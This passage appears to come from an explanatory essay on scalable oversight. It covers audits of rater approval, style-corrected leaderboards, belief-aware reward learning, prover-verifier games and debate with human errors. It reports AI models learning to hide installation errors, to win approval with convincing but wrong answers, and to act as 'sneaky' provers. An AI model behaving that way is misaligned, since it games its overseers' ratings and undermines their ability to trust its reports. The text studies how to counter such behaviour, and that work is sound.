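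An AI's confidence can also be used to choose which items humans rate. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI's verdict when it was confident and used the majority verdict of human raters for the rest. This was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the human raters also saw the AI's quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. The method worked because the AI's confidence was fairly accurate and people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. It wouldn't catch errors the AI made with high confidence.

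### Checking a sample against the truth

An audit can detect errors that raters share. The developer picks some outputs at random and pays experts to check each one carefully, giving them enough time to do so. In the example of 1,000 questions, raters approved 90% of the trained model's answers although only half were correct. An audit of 100 answers would put the share of correct ones at about 50%, with a standard error of five points, which is easily precise enough to show that approval had become misleading.

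An audit of the convincing answers would also produce the 53% figure that raters lack. Robertson's coin study suggests that telling raters this figure may not help, but the developer can use it to correct the ratings without asking anyone to be more sceptical. Each new version of the model would need a new audit.

Correcting the average doesn't identify which answers are wrong. The audit has to affect the reward to do that. Suppose an approved answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. Auditors check a random share $q$ of approved answers and impose a penalty $L$ on each wrong one they find. An approved wrong answer gets $1-qL$ on average, which is worse than a rejection only if $L>1/q$. If auditors check 2% of approved answers, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the reward for approval. Such rare, large penalties would make training unstable, so a developer might prefer to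 audit more answers.

Audits counter both incentive neglect and lack of information because they don't rely on the ordinary rater's judgment. They need someone who can establish the truth, even if doing so is expensive. Lang and colleagues suggest a related compromise, in which developers mix a few expensive evaluations based on everything the AI did with many cheap ones based on part of it.

### Taking style out of the score

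Leaderboards can correct for style after people have voted. LMArena, where Meta's specially tuned Llama 4 model did so well, publishes rankings with such a correction. The usual method adds measurable features of style to the formula for predicting votes:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma\Big(\theta_1-\theta_2+\gamma\big[f(y_1)-f(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the strengths of the two models, $f$ measures a feature such as length or the number of headings, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature across all the votes. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\theta$ alone. General suspicion can't change the weight $w$ on persuasive features in a rater's verdict, but this method removes it.

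The correction can remove too much, because the formula doesn't separate the part of $\gamma$ that is bias from the part that is a sensible response to quality. It also works only for features a program can count. An invented statistic adds little to an answer's length, so adjusting for length would remove almost none of the statistic's effect.

Some of the preference for style arises after raters have finished. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models acting as judges on pairs of answers designed to differ in one feature, such as length or jargon. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time, and they disagreed with the majority human preference in 39.4% of all comparisons. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Better raters alone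 wouldn't solve this problem, because the reward model exaggerates patterns in their preferences.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

The procedure closest to a direct remedy for incentive neglect accounts for raters' mistaken beliefs during training. Lang and colleagues treat a rating as a judgement of what the rater thought had happened, whereas standard RLHF treats it as a judgement of what really happened. If the developer knows the rater's belief $B(s\mid o)$, the learning algorithm can look for values $G$ that would lead someone with that belief to make the rater's choices.

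In the 1,000-question example, a rater with out-of-date beliefs prefers a convincing answer because it seems 73% likely to be correct, against 22% for an unconvincing one. Standard training infers that the rater values convincingness, whereas an algorithm given these two figures would infer that the rater values correctness. If the developer wrongly assumed that the rater believed the true figures, 53% and 25%, the algorithm would overestimate by 82% how much the rater cares about correctness, but would still rank correct answers above wrong ones.

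Lang and colleagues tried the method on the software-installation examples, with simulated raters:

| Example | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF learned to | Belief-aware training learned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Install and log errors | Stop (best) |
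| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% chance of success | Skip the installation | Install with default logging (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% chance of success | Log too much | Install with default logging (best) |

The new method found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the successes, the second CUDA case, to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

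Their Theorem 5.2 describes what ratings can't reveal. Suppose we add some function $G'$ to the true values $G$. The rater's choices stay exactly the same if

$$\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0\quad\text{for every observation } o.$$

If $G'$ is also a possible total of rewards for individual states, the algorithm can't distinguish $G+G'$ from $G$, however many comparisons it is given. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such functions the ambiguity. Constants also cancel, but they don't change which policy is best.

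In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, the ratings determine only the average of their values. Values of 11 and 11 fit the ratings, but so do 21 for success with hidden errors and 1 for success without. An algorithm that chose the second pair would teach the agent to hide errors. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, so the ratings are enough.

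When there is no ambiguity, Theorem 5.4 shows that small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred values. But someone still has to estimate the belief, which differs from person to person. Lang and colleagues also doubt that people form beliefs about everything an agent did, and suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this line of work.

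Chatbots pose a further obstacle. In the software examples, the learning algorithm has a record of what happened, including the hidden errors, so it can apply the inferred values to real events. A chatbot developer who learns that raters want correct answers still has to find out which answers are correct. The method therefore seems better suited to agents whose actions leave a complete record than to answers that nobody can check.

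### Training for answers that are easy to check

A developer can also change what the model learns to write. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to solve school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
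2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The prover's new solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier keeps adjusting its discount as the prover changes, which Lang and colleagues' fixed rater couldn't do. The verifier doesn't need information about the prover's incentives, because the known answers show which convincing solutions were wrong.

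Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over successive rounds of training. When the researchers instead trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge and eventually almost unreadable.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. Over successive rounds the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. Both that result and the finding that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes come from a pilot study with design flaws. The evidence that training for checkability helps people is therefore stronger than the evidence that training only for convincingness doesn't help them.

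The model trained to write checkable solutions solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee avoid it by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, while keeping the same final answer.

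With smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that the single model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They didn't test the translations on people. This matters because 43% of the translated solutions reach a wrong answer, and a translator that made those easier to believe would make the procedure rely more on the rater's scepticism.

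Both methods need problems with known answers. For questions without known answers, developers would have to hope that a model trained on maths still writes checkable solutions, which neither study tested.

### Allowing for errors that nobody can locate

The remaining approach is to assume that people will make systematic mistakes and try to design oversight that still works. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a debate in which Alice defends a claim, Bob attacks it, and human judgments settle the small questions the claim depends on. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones.

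Under this proposal, Bob can also choose a rule for rejecting human answers and replace any rejected answer with whatever he likes, provided the rule applies to no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. An argument that depends on one persuasive but mistaken judgment should fail, because Bob can overturn that judgment. The judge doesn't have to be suspicious of Alice, since the rules already allow for the judge's errors.

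People who are right about 99% of ordinary questions could still be wrong about most of the questions that come up in debates. Out of a million ordinary questions, they would get 10,000 wrong, and skilled debaters might steer every debate towards those. Irving acknowledges this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what $\varepsilon$ should be. Many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with people's judgments, so no experiment can measure how often people are wrong about them. Dai also worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions relevant to a particular claim, and that Alice might then be unable to defend the claim even if it were true.

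Irving offered two partial answers to the question of how large $\varepsilon$ should be. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can give better answers, which developers can compare with ordinary judgments to roughly estimate the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It would set $\varepsilon$ near the highest value that still allows useful work, and people's real error rate could be higher.
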